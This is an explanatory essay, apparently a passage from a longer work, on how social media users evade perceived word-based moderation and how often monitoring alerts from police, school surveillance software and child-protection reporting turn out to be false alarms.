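People in China who disguise Xi Jinping's name know that censors look for it. On TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, most people who write "unalive" or "seggs" are guessing whether the platform looks for the words they avoid, because the companies do not disclose in detail how they rank or hide posts. Interviews show what users believe about moderation and captions show what they write, but neither shows directly what the platform does.

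### What TikTok creators say

In June and July 2022, two researchers interviewed 19 people who had used algospeak on TikTok, for a study of why creators change their words. To find them, the research team listed 70 known terms, searched for videos that used those terms, and wrote to 198 of the creators. The interviewees were 19 to 32 years old, mostly American, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Their videos covered subjects including sex education, gay and lesbian life, comedy and books.

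The creators interviewed said they changed words mainly to keep TikTok from removing or hiding videos that, in their view, broke no rule. They also wanted their usual audience to find and understand the videos. Many had learned by trial and error which subjects caused trouble, and others had copied fellow creators. Nearly all believed that TikTok searches on-screen text, captions and hashtags for keywords. Seven suspected that it also analyses the sound, and one of them whispered anatomical terms. Some added the words "fake body" to clips of people in light clothing, hoping the software would not classify the clips as nudity.

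The creators had four main complaints:

- The software ignored context. One woman's educational video about sexual assault came down for harassment, and she found that such videos stayed up if she disguised the word "harassment".
- Some removals seemed random. TikTok took down a joke about flicking the Bean, a large sculpture in Chicago.
- Worse material stayed up. A sex educator lost a video with an anatomical diagram but kept seeing explicit clips.
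- Moderation seemed biased against gay, Black and disabled people. One creator posted a video about LGBTQ issues 11 times before it reached a normal audience.

The complaint about context is plausible, because Perspective made the same mistake with most of the HateCheck sentences that quoted hatred to condemn it. The other complaints are harder to judge without TikTok's records. A video can also disappear because a viewer reported it, and someone who loses a video will notice similar ones that survive.

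The researchers also looked only for people who used algospeak, and left out videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. So the interviews can't show how common algospeak is or how much of it is harmless.

All 19 creators said they had less trouble once they used algospeak, and one put its success rate at 90%. Twelve thought TikTok's software gradually learned the codes. Several found that new words such as "unalive" worked better than respellings, which fits the tests in which language models caught respellings most easily. But creators disagreed about when a code was necessary. One who discussed abortion rights in plain words was surprised that others thought TikTok was checking.

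### What Chinese film captions show

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied the captions in 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots in Chinese. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually have far more followers. Film plots contain plenty of violence and sex, and the narrator's words appear as captions in the picture. Creators often change a word in the caption but not in the speech, so viewers can still hear the original.

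Zhao used image-recognition software to extract the captions, then looked for one kind of disguise, in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters. One caption, for example, kept the first character of *jing ling* ("elf") but replaced the second with an L. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples picked out such terms and predicted the originals. Zhao checked every prediction, using the full caption or the video where necessary, and kept only those that seemed certain enough. This produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

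The counts are a lower bound because the dictionary leaves out emoji, euphemisms, missing words and soundalikes written in Chinese characters. It also leaves out very short abbreviations, which could stand for too many things. Zhao chose to miss some altered terms rather than include wrong ones, and could not estimate how many the dictionary missed.

About 80% of the channels altered words, but they usually wrote the plain word, and only 15% of the videos contained an altered term. Zhao's counts by topic add up to about 90,000 altered uses out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%. The rate was highest for words about killing, at 5.5%. A keyword filter that listed the original words would still have matched about 97% of their uses, as far as this method can detect. For an authority looking for real murders, nearly all of those matches would be false alarms, because the captions describe films.

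Creators also altered words that few people would consider sensitive, such as "first" and "most". Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce it against merchants. Creators of film recaps seem to have adopted the rule too, although their videos are not advertisements.

The alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an embedded advertisement, after allowing for caption length, the creator's popularity and differences between channels. Zhao had expected creators with sponsors to be more careful, since they had more to lose. In videos with advertisements, creators altered more superlatives (3.0% against 2.2%) but fewer words about the police (1.3% against 3.3%) than in other videos the same channels posted on the same days. They may have concentrated on what the platforms explicitly warn advertisers about. Zhao couldn't explain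 why they altered other words less often, and only 498 videos from 26 channels had advertisements, so the result may not hold more widely.

### Belief and moderation

Zhao argues that algospeak depends more on what users believe about moderation than on what platforms moderate. Douyin's vice-president, Liang Li, has said that the strict word rules apply only to people selling goods, and that the need to write "rice" (*mi*) for "money" is a rumour. Creators who sell nothing still alter such words. Zhao attributes this to a lack of trust among creators who have seen others punished or watched their own audience rise and fall without explanation.

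Creators can also buy programs that warn them about risky terms. Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran the sample through two of these programs. One flagged 947 terms that the creators had left unaltered, and the other flagged 3,116. Together, the programs flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered. The programs' makers have a reason to warn too often, because a customer whose video is removed will blame them for a missed word but may never notice that a warning was unnecessary.

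Creators' habits differ from the published rules, but these findings don't show that the habits are mistaken. Zhao had no data on what Douyin removes or hides, so the claim that many altered words are safe depends on the company's own statements. The captions contain almost no disguised versions of Xi's name, and Zhao suspects that creators avoid the most dangerous subjects altogether. If so, counting altered words misses the strongest effect of censorship.

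Word substitutions can also spread from one platform to another. Someone who posts the same video on Douyin and YouTube has to follow the rules of whichever platform is stricter, or whichever they believe is stricter. Viewers on YouTube then read captions written for Douyin's rules.

### Spelling variants on Instagram

Researchers know which words Instagram restricted. It blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and attached warnings to others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users adopted new spellings of the restricted tags.

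A follow-up on the same data, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), counted 672 spelling variants of 17 restricted tags, about 40 for each. In 51% of the posts, users included at least one variant and none of the original tags. A filter that listed only the 17 originals would have missed those posts.

According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Chancellor and colleagues found that people used the variant spellings more often than the original tags, and that posts with variants contained more talk of self-loathing and self-harm. The conclusion in the university's press release, *Banning words on Instagram doesn't help—it makes it worse* (2016), is stronger than the data support, because the researchers found posts through tags about eating disorders, and anyone who stopped posting after the restrictions would have dropped out of the data. The people who learned new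 spellings may already have been the most committed users.

Removing a whole community may work better than restricting its words. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* also reports that after Reddit closed several hate forums in 2015, members who stayed on the site reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. That figure excludes people who left, and the two cases involve different kinds of harm.

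Listing the variants would also create false alarms. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counted altered TikTok tags that its researchers classed as ways to evade moderation. One was a misspelled tag about recovery, and 69 of its 138 uses appeared next to the ordinary tag "recovery". Some of those users may have been disguising harmful posts, but others were probably trying to get better. The press release suggested a gentler approach of having Instagram's search box offer terms related to recovery.

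### Whether platforms suppress the words

*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) distinguishes removing a video from suppressing it, which means showing it to fewer people. Creators can see when a video has been removed, but suppression, often called shadow banning, is much harder to detect because a small audience may just mean that the video was dull.

YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny that they suppress individual words, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). A YouTube spokesperson said the company has no list of banned or restricted words. All three said they remove or limit only posts that break published rules, and that they tell the user when they do.

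The platforms' record gives users some reason to doubt this. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ. TikTok said this had been a blunt measure against bullying and was no longer in use. Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025. But these cases concern kinds of people and subjects, and a platform could suppress a subject without using a word list, in which case changing one word might not help.

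TikTok's search function does treat some words differently. When the interview team searched for its 70 algospeak terms in 2022, three brought up a helpline or a reminder of the rules instead of videos. TikTok had therefore recognised some codes as well as plain words. A blocked search doesn't show that TikTok also hides videos containing the word from people's feeds.

The best recent audit of TikTok tests political stance rather than vocabulary. For *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026. The accounts took opposing sides on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or immigration enforcement. When the researchers treated each hourly count as separate evidence, one side seemed to reach far fewer people, with odds against chance of more than 10¹⁴⁰ to one. But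 a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so thousands of counts contain little more information than one. When the researchers gave each account a single value, the difference disappeared.

To test the first method, they assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The first method still produced a significant result 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the method based on accounts. Creators who compare view counts across their own videos risk a similar mistake. In a representative American survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, 44% of people who thought a platform had shadow banned them had concluded this from a fall in likes, views or other reactions.

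The audit does not rule out a fairly large penalty. Ibrahim and Girmay measured the gap on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither side tends to reach more people for its number of followers. They found 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, but with so few accounts they could rule out only gaps above about 0.5. At 0.5, an account from the favoured side would do better in three out of four comparisons with an account from the other side. The audit would also miss a penalty on particular words if the creators already avoided those words.

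There is little evidence on whether TikTok suppresses individual words. Gizmodo reports that the advocacy group Accelerate Change compared paired videos and concluded that TikTok was suppressing messages about voting. TikTok disputed the figures, and Gizmodo couldn't verify the group's estimate of the total effect. The linguist Adam Aleksic told Reuters, in *Algospeak*, that TikTok suppresses "kill", but the interview includes no measurements. A convincing test would need many accounts to post near-identical videos, with the plain word randomly assigned to some of them.

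In 2025, people posting about the Los Angeles protests against immigration raids called the protests a "music festival" to get past censorship they assumed was happening. BBC News reports that Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. Viewers enjoyed being in on the joke and reacted more to the coded videos, which made them more popular than ordinary ones. Users then took that popularity as proof that the plain words were being suppressed.

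Respelling as a precaution can still make sense for an individual creator. Suppose that a respelling puts off 1% of viewers and that removal would lose all of them. If the respelling lowers the chance of removal from, say, 3% to 1%, it saves more viewers on average than it loses. A creator would need well over a thousand test videos to detect a difference that small, so most people will go on respelling whether it works or not.

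### Coded hate

People also use coded terms to spread abuse. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes a study by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe of comments under one TikTok video, a Daily Mail clip of Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The video had 131,000 comments within about a week. The researchers found emoji, numbers and symbols that stood for neo-Nazi ideas or insulted ethnic groups. Some users explained to others how to use the codes, which can help newcomers learn them, but moderators can read the explanations too.

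Gentile and O'Keefe chose the video because it was very popular and controversial, so it can't show how common such codes are on TikTok. A much larger study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, followed antisemitic language across more than 15 platforms. In *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) describes how words from extremist forums reach a wider public while keeping their original meaning for insiders. Terms that sounded like harmless slang spread much further than openly abusive ones, which mostly stayed where they began. For example, nearly three-quarters of the uses of one group of compound slurs were on the forum 4chan.

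As a coded word spreads, it becomes a less reliable sign of hatred. Benzoni describes a term that comes from an antisemitic conspiracy theory and is now used by health and wellness creators for processed food. Some of these creators know what it implies, while others seem to have picked it up as ordinary slang. If a monitor flags every use, reviewers have to work out what each writer knew.

Benzoni's team started with about 1,000 keywords that the institute had developed over years, and only 30% to 50% of the matches were relevant. A language model then sorted the matches and kept about 305,000 posts, which implies that the keywords had also matched roughly 300,000 to 700,000 irrelevant ones. The keywords were precise compared with the earlier examples, but the researchers were looking for a fairly common kind of abuse with specialised words. They also couldn't find posts that contained none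 of the words on their list. Benzoni recommends watching for old forum slang that suddenly becomes more common in mainstream use, which could reveal a code before a blocklist includes it.

Coded hate may stay online for reasons other than fooling a filter. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right audio trends on TikTok, found that very little hateful material disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit. It suggests that TikTok relies heavily on users to report such videos, and people who enjoy them are unlikely to do so. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai and found coded terms in at least 11% of them. Even if the true share is two or three times as high, most of the videos reached teenagers without coded terms.

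### Protection and its costs

The case for algospeak is that it lets people discuss legitimate subjects that crude software would block. An assault survivor, for example, harms nobody by respelling a word to keep an educational video online. Kendra Calhoun, who co-wrote the linguistic study of TikTok described earlier, told Yates (2024) that TikTok's moderation falls hardest on people who are already marginalised (*How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*). News organisations have similar trouble. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found that automated systems often flagged its reports on Nazi history and terrorism, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*.

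In *We are going to kill "unalive"*, the blogger and technologist Anil Dash (2026) argues against respellings, partly because they also defeat filters that readers choose for themselves. Someone who has asked an app to hide posts about suicide may still see a post that says "unalive". The reader can add that word to the list, but only after encountering it, and will have the same trouble with the next one. Dash accepts content warnings and established abbreviations, but urges creators to write plainly and see what happens, since some of the limits they fear may not exist. Creators whose income depends on TikTok will find that advice harder to follow than people with a personal website.

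Codes can also make serious subjects harder to follow. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos about Epstein in one day. He told the BBC that much of the audience won't know whom he means. "Unalive", by contrast, is so widely understood that people now use it where no filter exists. In Illinois Public Media's *From cool to selfie to slay*, Aleksic describes a Seattle museum that used it in a text about Kurt Cobain's suicide, and pupils who write essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself". Some people may find the word gentler, but others will think it trivialises a death.

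Sex educators, film reviewers and schoolchildren respell words for harmless reasons, which also makes a respelling a weaker warning sign for monitors. Platforms could reduce harmless algospeak by considering context and telling creators exactly why they removed a video. Zhao also recommends more openness about the rules. But precise explanations would also help abusers work out which words to change.

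## Records of alerts from police, child protection, schools and platforms

Organisations that receive alerts rarely publish how many turn out to be harmless. Companies that sell monitoring software to American schools do not disclose their false alarm rates, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), so outsiders learn them only where a school has kept its own count. Most of the available figures come from records requests, court testimony and legally required reports.

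### Police searches of social media

In July 2016 the police in Corvallis, a university town in Oregon, subscribed to DigitalStakeout, a service that searches public posts for keywords. Glencora Borradaile and two colleagues at Oregon State University obtained its logs and published an audit in 2020. The logs contained 7,240 links to posts, and the researchers analysed the ones from Twitter.

They used the tweets returned by the service's "Narcotics" search to work out its keywords, which included "snow", "hop" and "party". Whoever wrote the list had included this slang to catch coded talk about drugs, but the tweets it returned were almost always about things like the weather, beer and children's parties. The search also looked for marijuana, which was legal in Oregon throughout the subscription.

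The service also had faults unrelated to slang. One search used "Benton", the name of the county, and returned tweets from Benton County in Washington and Bentonville in Arkansas. The searches also seemed to stop after 100 tweets a week, so false alarms could use up the week's quota before a real threat appeared. The service collected only tweets tagged with the writer's location, which Twitter turns off by default.

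In February 2018 someone was arrested for tweeting threats of a shooting on the university's campus. The police still subscribed to DigitalStakeout, but the tweets were reported through an anonymous tip line. One missed threat is not enough to estimate recall. If the tweets had no location tag, no choice of keywords would have caught them.

Human reviewers made mistakes too. During a trial of the same service, an agent at the Oregon Department of Justice searched for #BlackLivesMatter and found supportive tweets by one of the department's lawyers. The agent wrote a memo describing them as possible threats to the police, which turned out to violate state law. A better keyword list would not have prevented this, because the agent misjudged the tweets after reading them.

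Federal agencies search on a larger scale. *Social Media Monitoring*, a guide from EFF, which campaigns against such surveillance, reports that postal inspectors searched social media for words such as "protest", "destroy" and "attack". An inspector general later concluded that they had no legal authority for these searches, which were unrelated to the mail. The Department of Homeland Security monitors posts by asylum seekers and other immigrants, and in June 2025 the State Department told student visa applicants to make their profiles public so that officials could vet them. EFF complains that Homeland Security has offered no transparency about its programme, so outsiders cannot judge its precision.

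For *Managing ‘Threats’*, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2015) interviewed British police officers who monitored protests. The officers looked for "threat words" such as "guns", "flares" and "knife", tried to estimate how many people would attend, and identified organisers. To a lesser extent, they also used sentiment analysis to judge the mood of the crowd. They bought the software from commercial suppliers, who had often designed it for marketing. Protesters who expect the police to read their posts may well have a reason to hide their opinions, which people writing about a product seldom have.

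The officers said they combined the results with other intelligence and relied on their professional judgement, which should limit the harm from a wrong mood score. But even a correct score covers only people who post. In Corvallis, 1–2% of residents identify as Black, while Borradaile and colleagues judged from profiles that 6.5% of the people who tweeted there with a location tag were Black. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the average mood of such tweets may be a poor guide to the mood of a town.

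### Alerts about pupils' writing

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to screen what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six said they had a team of people to check the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, including outside school.

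The best count of alerts comes from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms, about a quarter. One pupil was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also reported nudity in a photography class's work, but pupils who had kept copies of the pictures showed that it was wrong. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alarms.

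Even so, more than a third of the alerts were worth some attention, a far higher precision than in the earlier example with 10 million messages. One reason is that schools look for signs of distress and bullying as well as planned violence, and the first two are not rare among teenagers. Pupils also often don't realise that software screens their chats, so few have a reason to disguise what they write. The false alarms in Lawrence are therefore roughly what a school can expect before anyone tries to evade the program.

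The district received about four alerts a day, which a school system can easily read. The more serious harm comes from what adults do after an alert. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after her friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Gaggle was monitoring the chat, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

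Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to immediately report to the police any threat of mass violence against a school. Such a law gives staff a strong reason to report doubtful cases, much as fines do for the banks in Takáts's model.

The number of alerts varies widely between districts. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 pupils. In another district, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of those enrolled, were the subject of an alert in a single year, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At that district's arts school, about one in four pupils were. The Polk County programme may have received only the more serious alerts, so the rates at which the software flagged pupils may have differed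 less than these figures suggest.

School officials argue that the false alarms are worth it. In Lawrence, they said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, and all the threats came in the same ten months, they made up about 2% to 8% of the alerts. A counsellor in the district with 2,200 flagged pupils said an alert gave her a chance to meet pupils she did not know. Even a false alarm therefore had some value for her, though it seldom does for a police officer.

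An alert can lead to harm even when the pupil's distress is real. The alerts in Polk County led the authorities to hospitalise pupils against their will for a mental health assessment in 72 cases. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic. Some of these pupils may have been in serious danger, but the count doesn't show how many.

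In August 2025, current and former pupils sued the Lawrence school district. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reports that they accuse it of searching all pupils' expression without suspicion of wrongdoing. This objection would apply even if Gaggle made no mistakes.

### Too many reports to rank

The best records of overload come from child protection. American law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs it and passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. NCMEC received 19.85 million reports in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025).

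Most of these reports concern images and videos. Programs find many of these files by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The reports are therefore weak evidence about text classifiers, but they show how police cope when alerts arrive faster than anyone can investigate them.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, police forces and civil society. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but the researchers thought the bigger problem was that officers couldn't tell which to investigate first. Officers might receive two reports, each about someone uploading a single illegal image. One would lead nowhere and the other would lead to a person who was abusing a child, but officers couldn't tell which was which from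 the reports. Ranking alerts helps an overloaded reviewer only if the ranking reflects how serious the alerts are.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, describe a typical morning for a detective with eight new reports:

- The first two are almost identical, and each concerns one image that is decades old.
- The third contains a new video of abuse. After 30 minutes the detective realises that a report about the same user, from another platform, went to local police weeks ago.
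- Three more concern a well-known meme that is illegal to share but involves no child who needs rescuing. Closing them takes 15 minutes.
- The next contains a file that nobody at the platform has opened, so the detective gets a search warrant, only to find the same meme again.
- The last is a chat in which someone is blackmailing a child. The detective sends it to local police, who can help the family.

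Platforms could prevent some of this wasted work. The reporting form has a box for potential memes, and ticking it lets American police set the report aside. Many platforms leave the box empty or omit the uploader's IP address. Blackmailers often reuse the same sentences, so matching chat text could link reports about the same gang. But the form has no structured field for chat transcripts, and some platforms attach them as files that police may need a warrant to read.

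Operators usually improve a filter by telling its makers which alerts were useless. American law makes this difficult for the CyberTipline. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC, which runs it, counts as a government body or agent. If NCMEC or the police told platforms what to search for, the platforms' searches could count as warrantless government searches, and courts might exclude the evidence. NCMEC is therefore reluctant even to publish advice on how to write a good report.

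European records suggest that more reports don't necessarily produce more investigations. Denmark received 7,556 reports in 2022 and 10,918 in 2024, but the number of cases it opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097, or from about one for every three reports to one for every five. The reports may have become less useful, or the police may not have had time to investigate more of them. Sweden clearly had a backlog, since it ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with low-priority reports from as far back as 2018.

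### German reports and legal relevance

The German federal police (BKA) received 55,635 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and 205,728 in 2024, according to a BKA chart. The police, the interior ministry and the government's commissioner on child abuse said in a joint press release that 106,353 of the 2024 reports were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. The irrelevant share was slightly higher in 2023, when 89,336 of 180,287 reports were relevant, according to figures that members of the AfD party quoted in a parliamentary question, *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (Rudzka, Reichardt and colleagues, 2025).

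A report that the German police set aside as irrelevant may still come from a classifier that worked correctly. Platforms report what American law requires, and a picture can break that law without breaking German law. The police have to look at the picture before they can set it aside, so the report takes up police time whether or not the classifier was right.

The staff time taken up by irrelevant reports depends on how quickly staff can recognise them. The detective cited by Grossman and colleagues closes reports of memes in five minutes each. At that speed, 99,375 reports would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time employees. At 30 minutes each, they would take about 31 employees. A large police force could spare either number, so the number of irrelevant reports alone doesn't prove overload. Relevant reports take much longer, because someone has to identify a suspect and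 build a case.

The head of the BKA, Holger Münch, nevertheless said in 2025 that the reports were already overwhelming his officers. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA forwarded cases to state police forces about 16,000 times, or once for every 13 reports it received. Several reports can concern the same person, so the other 12 were not necessarily useless.

Later figures give no sign that the pressure has eased. The BKA still receives more than 10,000 reports a month, even though the EU law that allowed platforms to scan messages voluntarily has expired (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). In July 2026, *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe* (Patzig, 2026) reported that cases involving sexual images of teenagers had risen to a record number, partly because of AI, and that investigators were reaching their limits.

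The police can also pass on false alarms. In *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, Meister (2026) reports that the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing illegal material that turned out to be two legal YouTube videos. The BKA admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked about it. Meister concludes that nobody at the BKA had checked the videos.

Platforms report much lower error rates than the German figures might suggest, but they measure different things. The European Commission collected these:

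| Company | What counts as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A match with a known file that human reviewers did not confirm | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | An item restored after a user complained | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Yubo | An alert about new abuse images or grooming on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

Google's rates come from fewer than 2,000 flagged items a year. Meta's rate is probably too low, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. Yubo, a social app for young people, has the figures closest to text monitoring, since most of the cases it identified involved adults soliciting children, not pictures. Its false alarm share was more than 20 times Google's in 2024, though its precision of 87% would still be excellent for most of the systems described so far.

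Hash matching can stay precise even when the material it looks for is extremely rare. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as child abuse material, or one in 370,000. A text classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless item in 1,000 would have produced about 9.6 million false alarms across the same items.

Messages also make up a growing part of the work. NCMEC's reports about grooming in the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, while its total reports concerning the EU fell from 1.5 million to 0.95 million. NCMEC attributes part of the overall fall to end-to-end encryption, which prevents platforms from reading messages. Reports can therefore fall even when abuse does not, because platforms detect less of it.

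### Testimony about Meta's tips

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, and the trial in early 2026 produced evidence of an overloaded reporting system. On 24 February the jury heard from Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's division for exploited children. She had written to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with the police. Meta kept reporting the same memes, and its reports about hacked accounts named only the original owners, which gave officers no useful leads. About two-thirds of the American police units that specialise in crimes against children were declining Meta's tips at the time, according to Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*.

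A unit that refuses all of Meta's tips saves time but misses the real cases among them. For that unit, the recall of Meta's detection system falls to zero, however many abusers the system finds.

In March, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, responded to New Mexico officials who had called many of its tips "trash" by blaming federal reporting law for the large number of tips (Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). The law gives Meta a reason to report too much, and companies must report a meme that meets the legal definition however often it has appeared before. But the law doesn't stop them from labelling it as a meme. McNulty told the jury that platforms must report the material but can choose what else to include in the report.

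Meta sent many tips, but that doesn't show that it caught most of the abuse. Brian Levine, a computer scientist testifying for the state, read to the jury from a 2018 internal report, which said Instagram struggled to detect sexual conversations with children because private messages received little review. The documents he discussed were several years old, and McNulty said the quality of reports had improved over the past two years or so.

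### Meta raises its threshold

In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes, and announced that it would require much higher confidence from its systems before automatically taking down less serious content. For minor violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. It kept searching automatically for terrorism, child exploitation, fraud and other serious harms.

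Based on the arithmetic, this is the step an overloaded operator should take, with exceptions for the harms that matter most. Meta later reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. That doesn't prove its decisions became more accurate, because a company that removes half as many posts at the same accuracy will make about half as many mistakes.

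Meta tracks how much abuse gets through by estimating what share of the content people view breaks its rules. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% over the same period, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which means people saw roughly a third more violent content than before. Meta blamed the increases partly on people sharing more of this content. Whether halving mistaken removals justifies the increases depends on how one weighs deleting a harmless post against leaving a violent one up.

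Such estimates are possible only if reviewers can agree on what breaks the rules. Meta told a British parliamentary committee that it can't provide comparable figures for misinformation (Meta (2026)). The most common enforcement figures are even less informative. Between January and June 2026, Meta took action on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content and found more than 97% of them before users reported them, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* (2026). That percentage leaves out everything that neither Meta nor its users found, so it doesn't measure recall.

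### Flooding a monitor on purpose

Some people have tried to overload monitors. Activists named 21 October 1999 Jam Echelon Day and asked internet users to fill their emails that day with words such as "bomb" and "revolution". Their target was Echelon, a network that the United States and four allies used to intercept communications. The activists believed it searched for keywords. The text editor Emacs has a command, "spook", that adds random words of the same kind to a message.

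Besides using coded terms to hide real targets, people can flood a filter with false alarms. In the earlier example, reviewers found 57 targets a day under the strict setting. If 10,000 people each sent one message that set off an alert, the same reviewers would find about five. Ranking alerts by score might make this worse, because a message stuffed with trigger words could score higher than a real threat.

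But such a flood is easy to recognise, because real plotters don't usually write dozens of trigger words in a row. Participants who copy the same list also produce nearly identical messages, which a program can group into one alert. The intelligence agencies never said whether Jam Echelon Day had any effect, and many people doubted at the time that Echelon relied on simple keywords. If it didn't, the protest mainly drew attention to the surveillance.

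In 2020 the Dallas police asked the public to send videos of illegal activity at protests through an app. Fans of Korean pop music instead flooded the human reviewers with clips of their favourite singers, and the app soon went offline. The police blamed technical difficulties, so the fans may not have caused the failure.

The memes in the CyberTipline have much the same effect as a deliberate flood of alerts, although the people who share them aren't trying to overload anyone. Small changes to an image can prevent a program from recognising it as a known meme, and each version then takes up a detective's time. Similar alerts therefore have to be grouped before they reach reviewers.

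### The case for a noisy stream

People who work with these alerts seldom want to abolish them. Many of those interviewed for the Stanford study called the CyberTipline enormously valuable, and Grossman and colleagues report that it leads to children being rescued and offenders arrested. Münch said that a suspect was identified from 75% of leads in Germany. He expected the share to reach 95% if internet providers had to keep records of users' addresses for three months, which suggests that missing information, as well as false alarms, limits the police.

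The European figures give a rough estimate of how many reports police receive for each child identified. Austria received about 44,000 NCMEC reports between 2022 and 2024 and identified 25 children from them, or one child for every 1,800 reports. Denmark received about 28,000 reports and identified 294 children, or one for every 97. The two countries may count differently, and the Danish figures aren't final. If reading a report took 30 minutes on average, Denmark would spend about 48 hours reading for each child identified, and Austria about 890.

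Many people would accept even the Austrian figure, since identifying a child may end years of abuse. But when the police can't investigate every report that deserves it, officers who spend time closing reports of memes have less time for reports that might help identify another child. The officers whom Grossman and colleagues interviewed believed this was already happening.

The argument is also harder to apply to keyword searches of ordinary social media posts. The Corvallis logs recorded thousands of posts, but the one serious threat known from the period was reported through a tip line. To justify such searches, police would need to show how many real cases the alerts identified and how many of those they would have missed without the alerts.
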